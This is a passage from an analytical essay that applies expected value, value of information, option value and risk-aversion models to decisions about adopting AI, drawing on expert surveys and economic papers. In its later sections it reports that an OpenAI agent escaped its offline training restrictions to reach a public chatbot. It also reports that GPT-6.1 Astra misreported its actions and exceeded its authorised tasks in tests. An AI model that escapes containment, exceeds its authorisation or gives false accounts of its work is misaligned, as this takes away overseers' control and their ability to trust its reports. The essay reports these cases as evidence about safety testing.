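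|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 0.01% |
| One | 4/16 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6/16 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4/16 | 7.29% |
| Four | 1/16 | 65.61% |

The median risk is 0.81%, and there is an 11 in 16 chance that the true risk is below 1%, which the single figure of 6.25% did not show. The average of the distribution is still exactly 6.25%, and about two thirds of that comes from the one case in sixteen where all four conditions are likely. When the steps are independent, multiplying distributions instead of their averages shows the spread of possible risks without changing the average probability.

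The dispute about Froolow's lower figure is therefore partly about which summary to use. The essay used the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), which gives about 0.9% in the four-step example. This is reasonable for combining forecasts from different people, because it can stop a few high answers from dominating. Calculating an expected loss is a different task, because it requires averaging over cases that might be true. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500 points, the expected loss in the example is 0.0625 × 500 = 31.25 points, and using 0.9% would understate it by a factor of about seven.

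Drawing each condition's probability separately is a more serious problem, because it ignores correlations between them. Someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to control probably also expects developers to have trouble noticing and correcting failures. If the four probabilities are equally likely to be all 0.1 or all 0.9, the average risk is (0.01% + 65.61%) / 2, or about 33%. This is more than five times the 6.25% that comes from multiplying the four average probabilities of 0.5.

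Taking the ranges from survey answers also treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world. This is reasonable for an assessor who has no idea which respondents to trust, but the resulting distribution describes the assessor's beliefs and may not match any respondent's. The shape of the distribution is still useful despite these objections. A 6.25% risk that is the same in every case calls for a different response from a risk that is probably below 1% but might be 66%, because in the second situation research could reveal which case is true.

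### Panels that ask about harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced at least three substantive works. About two thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe.

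NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that participants gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if there are no further safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

That 10% matches the median answer on extinction or loss of power in the latest AI Impacts survey, but the two figures describe very different events. A financial crash caused by AI could meet the Delphi definition even if nobody died. The Delphi figure also covers only five years and assumes no new safeguards, while the AI Impacts question has neither limit. In spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of a third kind of event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Ten percent is roughly 800 million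 people, or 800 times the Delphi threshold for deaths.

None of these figures can show whether AI is good or bad on average, because none of the questions covers benefits. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 125 points. If it otherwise produces a gain of 10 points, its expected value is 9 − 12.5 = −3.5. If it otherwise produces a gain of 20, its expected value is 18 − 12.5 = 5.5. The Delphi study was designed to rank risks and work out who should address them, so it is useful for deciding where to put safeguards but not for judging whether to build AI. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains, for example, that participants judged how much each actor would be harmed if a hazard occurred.

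Subtracting one panel's expected harm from another's expected benefit gives a valid expected value if both panels used the same baseline, time horizon and scale, but the spread of outcomes can't be calculated from those two estimates. Suppose one panel gives AI a 50% chance of a 100-point gain and another gives it a 50% chance of a 100-point loss. The expected value is zero however the two are related. If the gain and loss always occur together, they cancel and the standard deviation is zero. If exactly one of them always occurs, the standard deviation is 100. If they are independent, it is about 71. Distinguishing these cases requires a survey question about the gain and loss together.

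The 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites comes closer, because it asked AI experts about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Respondents could weigh benefits against harms, but the question leaves out the rest of the world and everything after those twenty years. The 56% figure is the share of experts who expected a positive effect, not the probability of one. The AI Impacts question has a broader scope, but its categories are vague and nobody will be able to check the answers for a long time.

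### Who answers

The most common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. With a 10% response rate, if 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a similar loss of power, and nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere between about 5% and 95%.

A bias that large would be extraordinary. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked critics how large they thought the effect was, and suggested that worried researchers might be three times as likely to respond as the rest. If so, when 40% of respondents are worried, about 18% of those invited are, and the 51% in the latest round would correspond to about 26%. The headline figures would roughly halve, but a substantial minority of researchers would still see a serious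 risk.

AI Impacts defends its survey by pointing out that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates in 2023. This suggests that respondents were representative in the characteristics it could observe, but it is weaker evidence that their opinions were representative, since two people with the same job and background can differ in how much they worry about AI. Portfolio also reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round because their employers publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. It isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the averages.

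Self-selected audiences can give very different estimates from other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at a Harvard event an adapted version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The study lists self-selection as one likely reason, along with changes to the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys. AI Impacts at least recruits from a list of published researchers, rather than from people who chose to attend an event on the subject.

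### How the wording changes the answers

Clearer evidence that wording matters comes from the latest round, in which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2098. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take another 56 years. The 2023 round had a similar gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi called it senseless and advised readers to give the later date little weight. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

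Forecasts of the same event can differ with how the question is framed. In 2023, respondents who estimated the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who estimated its probability by a given year. Forecasts also change with the definition of the AI in question, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The review's definition requires human-level performance on most economically valuable work, which is easier to satisfy than HLMI's requirement of "every task".

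In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says it asked about the worst outcomes using four different wordings and obtained similar medians. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it is less helpful for expected values, which depend on means. In 2023, the mean estimate was 9% for "extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI and 16.2% for extinction or a similar loss of power from future AI, although both medians were 5%.

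The difference is large enough to affect the scoring example. If the 9% becomes 16.2% and the other four answers shrink in proportion, the expected value becomes negative when "extremely bad" scores below about −3.2, instead of −6.3. If the two extremes are so large that the other answers hardly matter, it becomes negative when the worst outcome is more than 1.3 times as bad as the best one is good, instead of 2.6 times. Because the two questions aren't equivalent, this tests how fragile the result is but doesn't correct it. It does suggest that an assessor should run the calculation with both figures.

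### Whether the forecasters have been right

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack skill in predicting AI's social effects. Answers have also been unstable between surveys. The date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest, but respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones included in 2016. The earlier date for high-level machine intelligence therefore might not mean that researchers consistently underestimate progress.

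Forecasting panels can ask questions that events will soon settle, so that researchers can score the answers and find out whose judgement deserves more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives predictions from spring 2026 of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, people chosen for their strong forecasting records. For eight-hour tasks, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028.

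Early results from similar exercises are mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. The errors were on questions about AI's place in the economy and society, which are more relevant to assessing its overall impact than benchmark scores are.

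## When studying first is worth the cost

Suppose a government has consulted experts and accepts B's probabilities and its expected value of +10. It can adopt B today, or pay for more research and decide afterwards. The expected value alone doesn't show which is better, since A has the same expected value and there is nothing left to learn about A. Research is worth paying for only if its findings could change the decision, and its value depends on how much better the new decision would be.

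### What perfect information is worth

The simplest version of the problem is a choice between adopting a technology and refusing it, with refusal worth 0. Someone who knows only the probabilities should adopt if the expected value is positive. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would adopt in the good cases and refuse in the bad ones. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from that knowledge. If *X* is the technology's score and E means "the average of", then

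expected value of perfect information = E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0)

The first term is the average result of deciding after learning the outcome, and the second is the average result of deciding now.

If the government knew B's outcome in advance, it would adopt B with probability 0.6, gaining 100 points, and refuse it with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 60. Deciding now is worth 10, so perfect information about B is worth 50 points. A is worth 10 and C is worth 235 with or without perfect information, so information about either is worth nothing. C has the same standard deviation as B, but the government would adopt C either way. If the baseline were 225 points higher, C's outcomes would match B's, and information about C would be worth 50.

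When the average is positive, perfect information is worth exactly the expected loss, because its only effect is to let people avoid every loss. When the average is negative, people would refuse by default, so the information is worth the expected gain. For example, B's expected value would be −10 if its bad outcome were −175, and perfect information would then be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. So neither a positive nor a negative average shows that further study is unnecessary.

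The same calculation applies to the 2023 survey answers. With scores from +2 to −2, the average researcher's forecast had an expected value of 0.39. Its expected loss was 0.18 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.36, so knowing the outcome in advance would be worth nearly as much as the technology itself. If "extremely bad" scores −10, the expected value is −0.33 and the information is worth the expected gain, 0.75. The real choice is more complicated than adopting or refusing high-level machine intelligence, but the figures show that learning more about the outcome can be valuable even when the average forecast is mildly positive.

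### A test that is sometimes wrong

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a test of B gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. The probabilities of the four combinations are:

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| B is good | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| B is bad | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The value of the test follows in three steps.

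1. A favourable result has probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. After one, the chance that B is good is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%, and adopting is worth about 67.9 points.
2. An unfavourable result has probability 0.44. After one, the chance that B is good is only about 27%, and adopting is worth about −63.6 points. The government refuses and gets 0.
3. Testing first is therefore worth 0.56 × 67.9 = 38 on average. Adopting at once is worth 10, so the test adds 28 points.

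Perfect information would add 50 points. The study adds 22 fewer because the government can still make two kinds of mistake. It wrongly refuses a good B with probability 0.12, which lowers the gain by 12 points, and wrongly adopts a bad one with probability 0.08, which lowers it by 10.

If testing delays B and the delay costs the world more than 28 points, the government should adopt at once. At a cost of 4 points a year, for example, it should wait up to seven years for the result. (The ten years of safety research in the earlier example made B safer. This test leaves B as it is, so all of its value comes from refusing B when it looks bad.)

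The value of studying first depends heavily on how accurate the test is. If the test is right with probability *q*, following it is worth 110*q* − 50 on average, which beats adopting at once only if *q* is above about 55%. Below that, B's expected value stays positive even after an unfavourable result, so the government would adopt anyway, and a test that is right 54% of the time would be worth nothing despite being better than chance.

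Information can't make a decision worse on average if people know how reliable it is, since they can always ignore it, but it can if they trust it too much. If the government believes the test is 80% accurate but it is really no better than a coin toss, following it is worth 5 points, half as much as adopting B without any test.

| Technology | Expected value | Value of perfect information | Value of an 80% test |
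|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 28 |
| C | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| B reflected | 10 | 48 | 26.8 |
| Rare disaster | 10 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| B with a bad outcome of −175 | −10 | 60 | 34 |

In the rare disaster example, the chance of disaster after an unfavourable result is still only about 4%, so most warnings are false. The government should heed them anyway, because a 4% chance of losing 980 points outweighs a 96% chance of gaining 20. A test that caught only half of the disasters but never raised a false alarm would be worth more than this one, at 4.9 points. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to value such a test.

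Research on AI is also more likely to reveal how probable a catastrophe is than whether it will happen. In the earlier example with four uncertain conditions, the average risk was 6.25%, but the true risk had an 11 in 16 chance of being below 1%. Suppose the technology gains 20 points if all goes well and loses 500 in a catastrophe. At a risk of 6.25% its expected value is −12.5, so an assessor would refuse it. If research could show how many of the four conditions are likely, the assessor could adopt the technology whenever the risk is below 1%, and the research would be worth about 12 points. If the risk were 6.25% in every case, the same research would be worth nothing.

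### When outcomes form a bell curve

B has two possible outcomes, but a forecast may allow for any outcome along a scale. If the forecast is a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a positive mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

expected value of perfect information = *s*·φ(*m*/*s*) − *m*·Φ(−*m*/*s*)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(−*m*/*s*) is the probability of an outcome below zero. The formula is again the expected loss. Each outcome is *m* + *sZ*, where *Z* follows the standard curve, so it is a loss when *Z* is below −*m*/*s*. Averaging the size of those losses, with every other outcome counted as zero, gives the two terms.

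With *m* = 10 and *s* = 10, the value is 10 × 0.242 − 10 × 0.159, or about 0.8 points. With *s* = 110, it is 110 × 0.397 − 10 × 0.464, or about 39. The mean is the same and the standard deviation is 11 times as large, but the information is worth about 47 times as much. It is worth little in the narrow forecast because the result is rarely below zero, and then not by much.

The value of perfect information depends on the shape of the forecast as well as its standard deviation. B has the same mean as the wider bell curve and about the same standard deviation, yet perfect information about it is worth 50 points instead of 39. For the rare disaster, perfect information is worth 9.8 points, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give about 35. An assessor who knows only the mean and standard deviation can use the formula as a rough guide, unless one improbable catastrophe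 dominates the forecast.

### Choices that nobody can undo

Waiting for an answer makes sense only if acting now would destroy the chance to use it. Suppose that adopting B at once brings an extra 20 points during the first year, and that by the end of the year everyone will know which of B's two outcomes lies ahead. The government's options are worth:

- Adopt now, with no way back: 20 + 10 = 30
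- Wait a year, then decide: 60
- Adopt now, with the ability to withdraw B before any harm: 20 + 60 = 80

Given the same probabilities, the government should adopt B at once and gain the extra 20 points if it can withdraw B later, but it should wait if it can't.

A government that based its decision on today's averages would wrongly choose to act now. It would value acting now at 30 points and waiting at only 10, since B's expected value will still be 10 next year. The 50 points this leaves out are the option value of waiting. This equals the value of perfect information because, in this example, waiting a year resolves all the uncertainty.

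Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced this concept, under the name quasi-option value, for decisions about developing natural land. A developer can build on a preserved forest later, but nobody can easily restore the forest once it has been built on. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) analysed a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are neutral towards risk.

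The ability to postpone a decision has option value only if people learn while they wait and are still free to act on what they learn. Fisher (1997) showed this in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* by comparing environmental models of option value with a standard theory of business investment.

An irreversible choice can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value is never negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. If B's extra first-year benefit were 60 points instead of 20, adopting B irreversibly would be worth 70, and the government should do so even though it would give up an option worth 50.

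The argument is also most reliable for all-or-nothing choices like this one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

Waiting is not always reversible either. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may also be irreversible. Delaying AI could cause a similar loss, because some people would die waiting for a medical advance from it. The chapter adds that estimates of option value are scarce. In one study of Costa Rican forests, option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same could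 easily be true of AI, where the choice of whose interests count can change a score by far more than 50 points.

### Adopting a technology gradually

A government can allow a technology in some sectors and not others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses. If it does, the harm begins at an unknown date. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one.

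Their planner is neutral towards risk and wants the highest expected total of output minus damage, with less weight on the distant future. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that there won't be one. This learning takes place at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should adopt it when

yearly gain in output > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

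The loss from being stuck with the new technology includes future damage and the output the old technology would have produced, minus what the new one produces. At first the two technologies are equally good, so adopting the new one brings no gain and no sector should do it. As the gain grows and the estimated risk falls, sectors with low potential damage adopt first, followed by those with high potential damage.

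Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% initial probability of disaster. They doubled a survey median of about 10% for existential risk to allow for other harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the affected sectors can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. As long as no disaster occurs, the planner's estimate of the risk falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

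Under this rule, these figures imply that the safest sectors adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. The most dangerous sectors wait longer, because a technology that improves faster also becomes more damaging faster. Faster improvement speeds up adoption when damages are smaller than the technology's output.

The length of the delay also depends heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4% a year. Damage that grows by 3.8% a year shrinks by only 0.2% a year after discounting, so it keeps about 82% of its initial weight after a century. Damage that grows by 2.6% shrinks by 1.4% a year and keeps about a quarter. Summed over all future years, the same initial damage therefore counts about seven times as much for a planner who is stuck with the faster-improving technology. The 60-year figure is more useful as an illustration of the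 mechanism than as advice on how long to wait.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A government could correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single tax rate for all sectors may fail, since the sectors that do the most harm to society may have the least to lose themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. In that case it would help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

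The model describes disasters that society survives, and it ignores risk aversion, which matters greatly in models that weigh growth against the risk of extinction. It also assumes that people will learn about the harms without using the technology, an assumption that has drawn the most direct criticism.

### Learning by using the technology

Fisher and Hanemann had already distinguished learning that doesn't depend on development from learning that does. Botanists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether the rock contains enough oil to sell. When only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger.

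*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. In its two-period model, the chance that regulators discover a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose full adoption brings 40 points of benefit per period, with a 50% chance that it also does 100 points of harm per period. The expected result is −10 per period, so without learning, nobody should adopt it. But if the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful and people can withdraw it, the expected value of trying it is −10 + 0.5 × 40 = +10. Waiting has an expected value of zero, because people learn about the harm only if the technology is adopted.

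If they can't withdraw it, full adoption is worth −10 − 10 = −20. Gans finds that a limited rollout may still make sense for a slightly pessimistic planner, since a small irreversible step puts less at risk and may reveal the harm.

The right assumption for AI depends on the kind of harm. Developers can check in a laboratory whether a model obeys instructions, but nobody can measure its effect on a generation of schoolchildren without putting it in schools. This second kind of harm may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

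A small pilot can be better than either full adoption or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these three choices for a company considering an AI system. If the company installs one now, it starts earning money immediately but gets only part of the benefit of later progress in AI. If it waits, it can see how good AI becomes before deciding. A pilot also leaves the decision open, and it builds skills in the company that make a later system more profitable.

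Tewari proves that a mean-preserving spread in the future quality of AI never lowers the value of waiting or of a pilot, and leaves the value of installing now unchanged. As with B, this is because a company that can still refuse benefits from good surprises and avoids bad ones.

This example, which multiplies his illustrative figures by 100, shows how uncertainty can favour the pilot. Installing a system costs 200. Its return next year is 100 times the company's skill times the quality of AI. The company's skill is 0.8, and a pilot costing 12 would raise it to 1.2.

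- If AI's quality next year is certain to be 1.6, the return would be 128 without the pilot and 192 with it. Neither covers the cost of 200, so waiting is worth 0 and the pilot is worth −12.
- If the quality is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.0, the average is the same. Without the pilot, even a quality of 2.0 gives a return of only 160, so waiting is still worth 0. With the pilot, it gives 240, a profit of 40. Allowing for the 50% probability and a 5% discount, this is worth 19, so the pilot is worth 19 − 12 = +7.

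Uncertainty can also make a pilot less valuable. If AI's quality is certain to be 3, the pilot adds 120 to next year's profit. If the quality is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the pilot adds nothing at 1 and 200 at 5, for an average of 100. Tewari stresses that uncertainty alone can't justify a pilot, which has to produce skills worth more than it costs. He works for a firm that invests in AI. His figures are invented for illustration, so the paper explains why small trials can be profitable but gives no evidence about how often they are. The model also covers only a company's profits, and its pilot makes the company more skilled but doesn't reveal whether the technology is harmful.

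A trial that reveals harm can be very valuable if the harm is proportional to the trial's size. Suppose people try B at a tenth of full scale and adopt the rest only if it goes well. The good case is still worth 100 points and the bad case loses only 12.5, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12.5 = 55. This is only 5 points less than if they knew the outcome in advance. But if even a small trial would cause the full loss of 125 in the bad case, the plan is worth 10, the same as adopting B everywhere at once.

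Containment has already failed in AI development. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent that was meant to work offline during training got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The incident seems to have caused no serious harm, but the delay shows why a developer can't assume an experiment with a dangerous system will stay small.

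### When waiting doesn't help

Even an excellent study is worthless if nobody will act on it. A company that has already promised investors a launch may release B whatever the tests show, and a government determined to ban B may do so even if the results are good. One way to check is to ask decision-makers before the study which results would change their minds. If they can't name any, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

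An answer can also come too late. A test that adds 28 points is useless if it takes five years and B will have spread too far to withdraw after two. The OECD chapter notes that ignorance is also a poor reason to wait if time won't resolve it. If the agnostics are right that nobody can learn whether humanity's distant future will be good, we would learn nothing about it from a twenty-year pause, though we might still learn whether engineers can control the systems.

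The most common objection to pausing is that rivals won't wait. Suppose a company can build B now, for an expected value of 10, or stop to run the 80% test. If the rival also waits and both companies accept the result, testing is worth 38. If the less careful rival from the earlier example builds B in the meantime, the world gets −12.5. With probability *w* that the rival waits, testing is worth 38*w* − 12.5(1 − *w*), which exceeds 10 only if *w* is above about 45%.

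So rivalry can remove all of a study's value, but it doesn't always. The calculation also suggests that an agreement between the two companies would make the study far more valuable, since raising *w* from 0.4 to 0.9 adds about 25 points. Tewari treats competition more simply, as a penalty for waiting that leads companies to install earlier. Neither calculation covers a company that can test while it prepares to launch, in which case the study may cause almost no delay.

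### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for complex tasks with less human help, after testing it. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users.

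According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to become "lazy" when a task was difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

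The case meets the main conditions for a useful study. OpenAI had set a launch date but hadn't yet released the model, and it was willing to act on an unfavourable result. Customers could keep using the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which was a reasonable alternative and so a more relevant comparison than no AI at all. Shelving the model also leaves OpenAI the option of releasing it later, since it can retrain the model and test it again.

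It is harder to judge whether the decision was correct. The press accounts don't identify the two evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how well the tests predict harm in ordinary use. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself. The company was under scrutiny for earlier security incidents, and its chief executive had just backed calls for slower development, so the test results may not have been the only reason. They are still the most specific reason OpenAI has given, and they concern behaviour that users would have had trouble detecting, since a model that misreports its actions also hides evidence of its mistakes.

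## How much risk a positive average can justify

Research can reduce the uncertainty about a technology but rarely removes all of it, so someone eventually has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Technology B has an expected value of +10 points, so a decision-maker who considers only expected value would accept it. Many people would still hesitate at a 40% chance of losing 125 points. They may doubt that the scores reflect how bad the loss would be, or they may want to give bad outcomes more weight than probability alone implies.

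### Diminishing returns and risk aversion

Suppose a worker can swap a $50,000 salary for a coin toss between $20,000 and $90,000. The toss is worth $55,000 on average, but most people would refuse it because gaining $40,000 would improve their lives less than losing $30,000 would worsen them. This is an example of diminishing returns to money. Someone who maximises the expected value of how well their life goes would also refuse the toss, even if they didn't mind risk itself.

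B's scores are in points of value, not dollars, so they should already account for diminishing returns. Someone who accepts the scores and probabilities but still refuses B is risk-averse about value itself.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, explains that the theory gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes less. For a gamble with two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worse one and adds the improvement from worse to better, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*) in place of the probability *p* of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the technologies are worth:

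- A: 10
- B: −125 + 0.6² × 225 = −44
- C: 100 + 0.6² × 225 = 181
- Rare disaster: −980 + 0.99² × 1,000 = 0.1

This person refuses B, barely accepts the risk of the rare disaster, and readily accepts C. A small change in weight can reverse the answer for B. Accepting it requires a weight above 125/225, or about 0.56, on the good outcome, so someone who treats a 60% chance as 55% will refuse.

Those who maximise expected value reply that spread deserves no weight of its own. If a loss scored at 125 points is worse than that, they say, the assessor should change the score. They also object that Buchak's rule can make people abandon their own plans. For example, a technology with a 70% chance of +100 and a 30% chance of −125 is worth −15 with the weights above, so a person following the rule prefers A. But a coin toss might come first, with heads giving +100 and tails giving a choice between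 A and the risky technology. Before the toss, the person values the plan to pick the risky technology at 37.6 and the plan to pick A at 32.5. If the coin lands tails, the person faces the original choice and picks A, abandoning the plan they preferred. A defender of Buchak can answer that people should judge whole plans and stick to them, but then they must sometimes choose an option they no longer prefer.

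Another argument for using expected value is that good and bad outcomes average out over many independent gambles. Ten thousand independent technologies like B would yield about 100,000 points in total, with a standard deviation of only 11,000. This is a good reason for an insurer to ignore the spread of a single policy, but the argument is weak for powerful AI because humanity may get to try it only once.

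Expected value also has the awkward consequence that a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in probability. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and offers an enormous reward for your wallet. If you give the claim any chance of being true, a big enough promise makes it rational to hand the wallet over. The same reasoning could justify almost any risk of extinction if AI's benefits had no upper limit.

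### A simple cutoff

Suppose AI multiplies everyone's consumption by *k* or, with probability *d*, kills everyone. Let a year of life at today's standard of living be worth *v* times a year's consumption, let death be worth zero, and let *g* be the gain from the extra consumption in the same units. Refusing gives *v*. Accepting gives *v* + *g* with probability 1 − *d*. Accepting is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − *d*)(*v* + *g*) is at least *v*, which means

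*d* ≤ *g* / (*v* + *g*)

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones estimates that *v* is about 6. US policy typically values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. He divides this by average annual consumption, which is about $40,000.

The gain *g* depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which here represents diminishing returns to consumption, not Buchak's kind of risk aversion. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility and *g* is the natural logarithm of *k*. At γ = 2, returns diminish faster and *g* = 1 − 1/*k*.

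If AI multiplies consumption by ten, *g* is 2.3 under logarithmic utility and the cutoff is 2.3/8.3, or about 28%. At γ = 2, *g* is 0.9 and the cutoff is 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. *g* can't exceed 1 at γ = 2 however rich AI makes people, so no increase in consumption justifies a risk above 1 in 7.

| Consumption multiplied by | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
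| 10 | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% | 7.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

The cutoff also depends on how much a person already consumes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold increase, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6.5%. As Jones points out, poor and rich people can therefore disagree about AI even if they agree about its dangers. Everyone faces the same extinction risk, so no single choice can suit both groups.

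### Jones's estimates

In the first of Jones's two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. One more year adds 10% to consumption but brings an expected loss of 1% of *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, so society should continue until *v* reaches 10. *v* rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. Under logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to rise from 6 to 10, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop when *v* reaches 5. Since *v* is already above that, society should never start. Jones stresses that he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.

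The second model is closer to the cutoff above because the risk arises once, when society adopts AI. It also includes a world without AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The discount rate is 1% a year after allowing for births. Jones calculates the largest acceptable risk for AI that raises growth to 10% and for AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, each with and without a halved death rate.

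| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 7.1%, half the 1 in 7 from the simple formula. The cutoff is lower because people would become much richer even without AI. With these growth and discount rates, ordinary growth alone provides half of everything they could gain from unlimited consumption.

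Longer lives matter far more than wealth when γ is 2 or 3. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy. So AI that doubles growth several times over but cures no diseases justifies little risk, while AI that cures most diseases could justify a lot, even with modest growth. Any single figure for acceptable risk cited from Jones therefore depends on which of these outcomes is expected.

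Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model to cover pauses. According to a correction from August 2025, an error had prevented the code from finding the best overall policy, and a pause is optimal in some cases.

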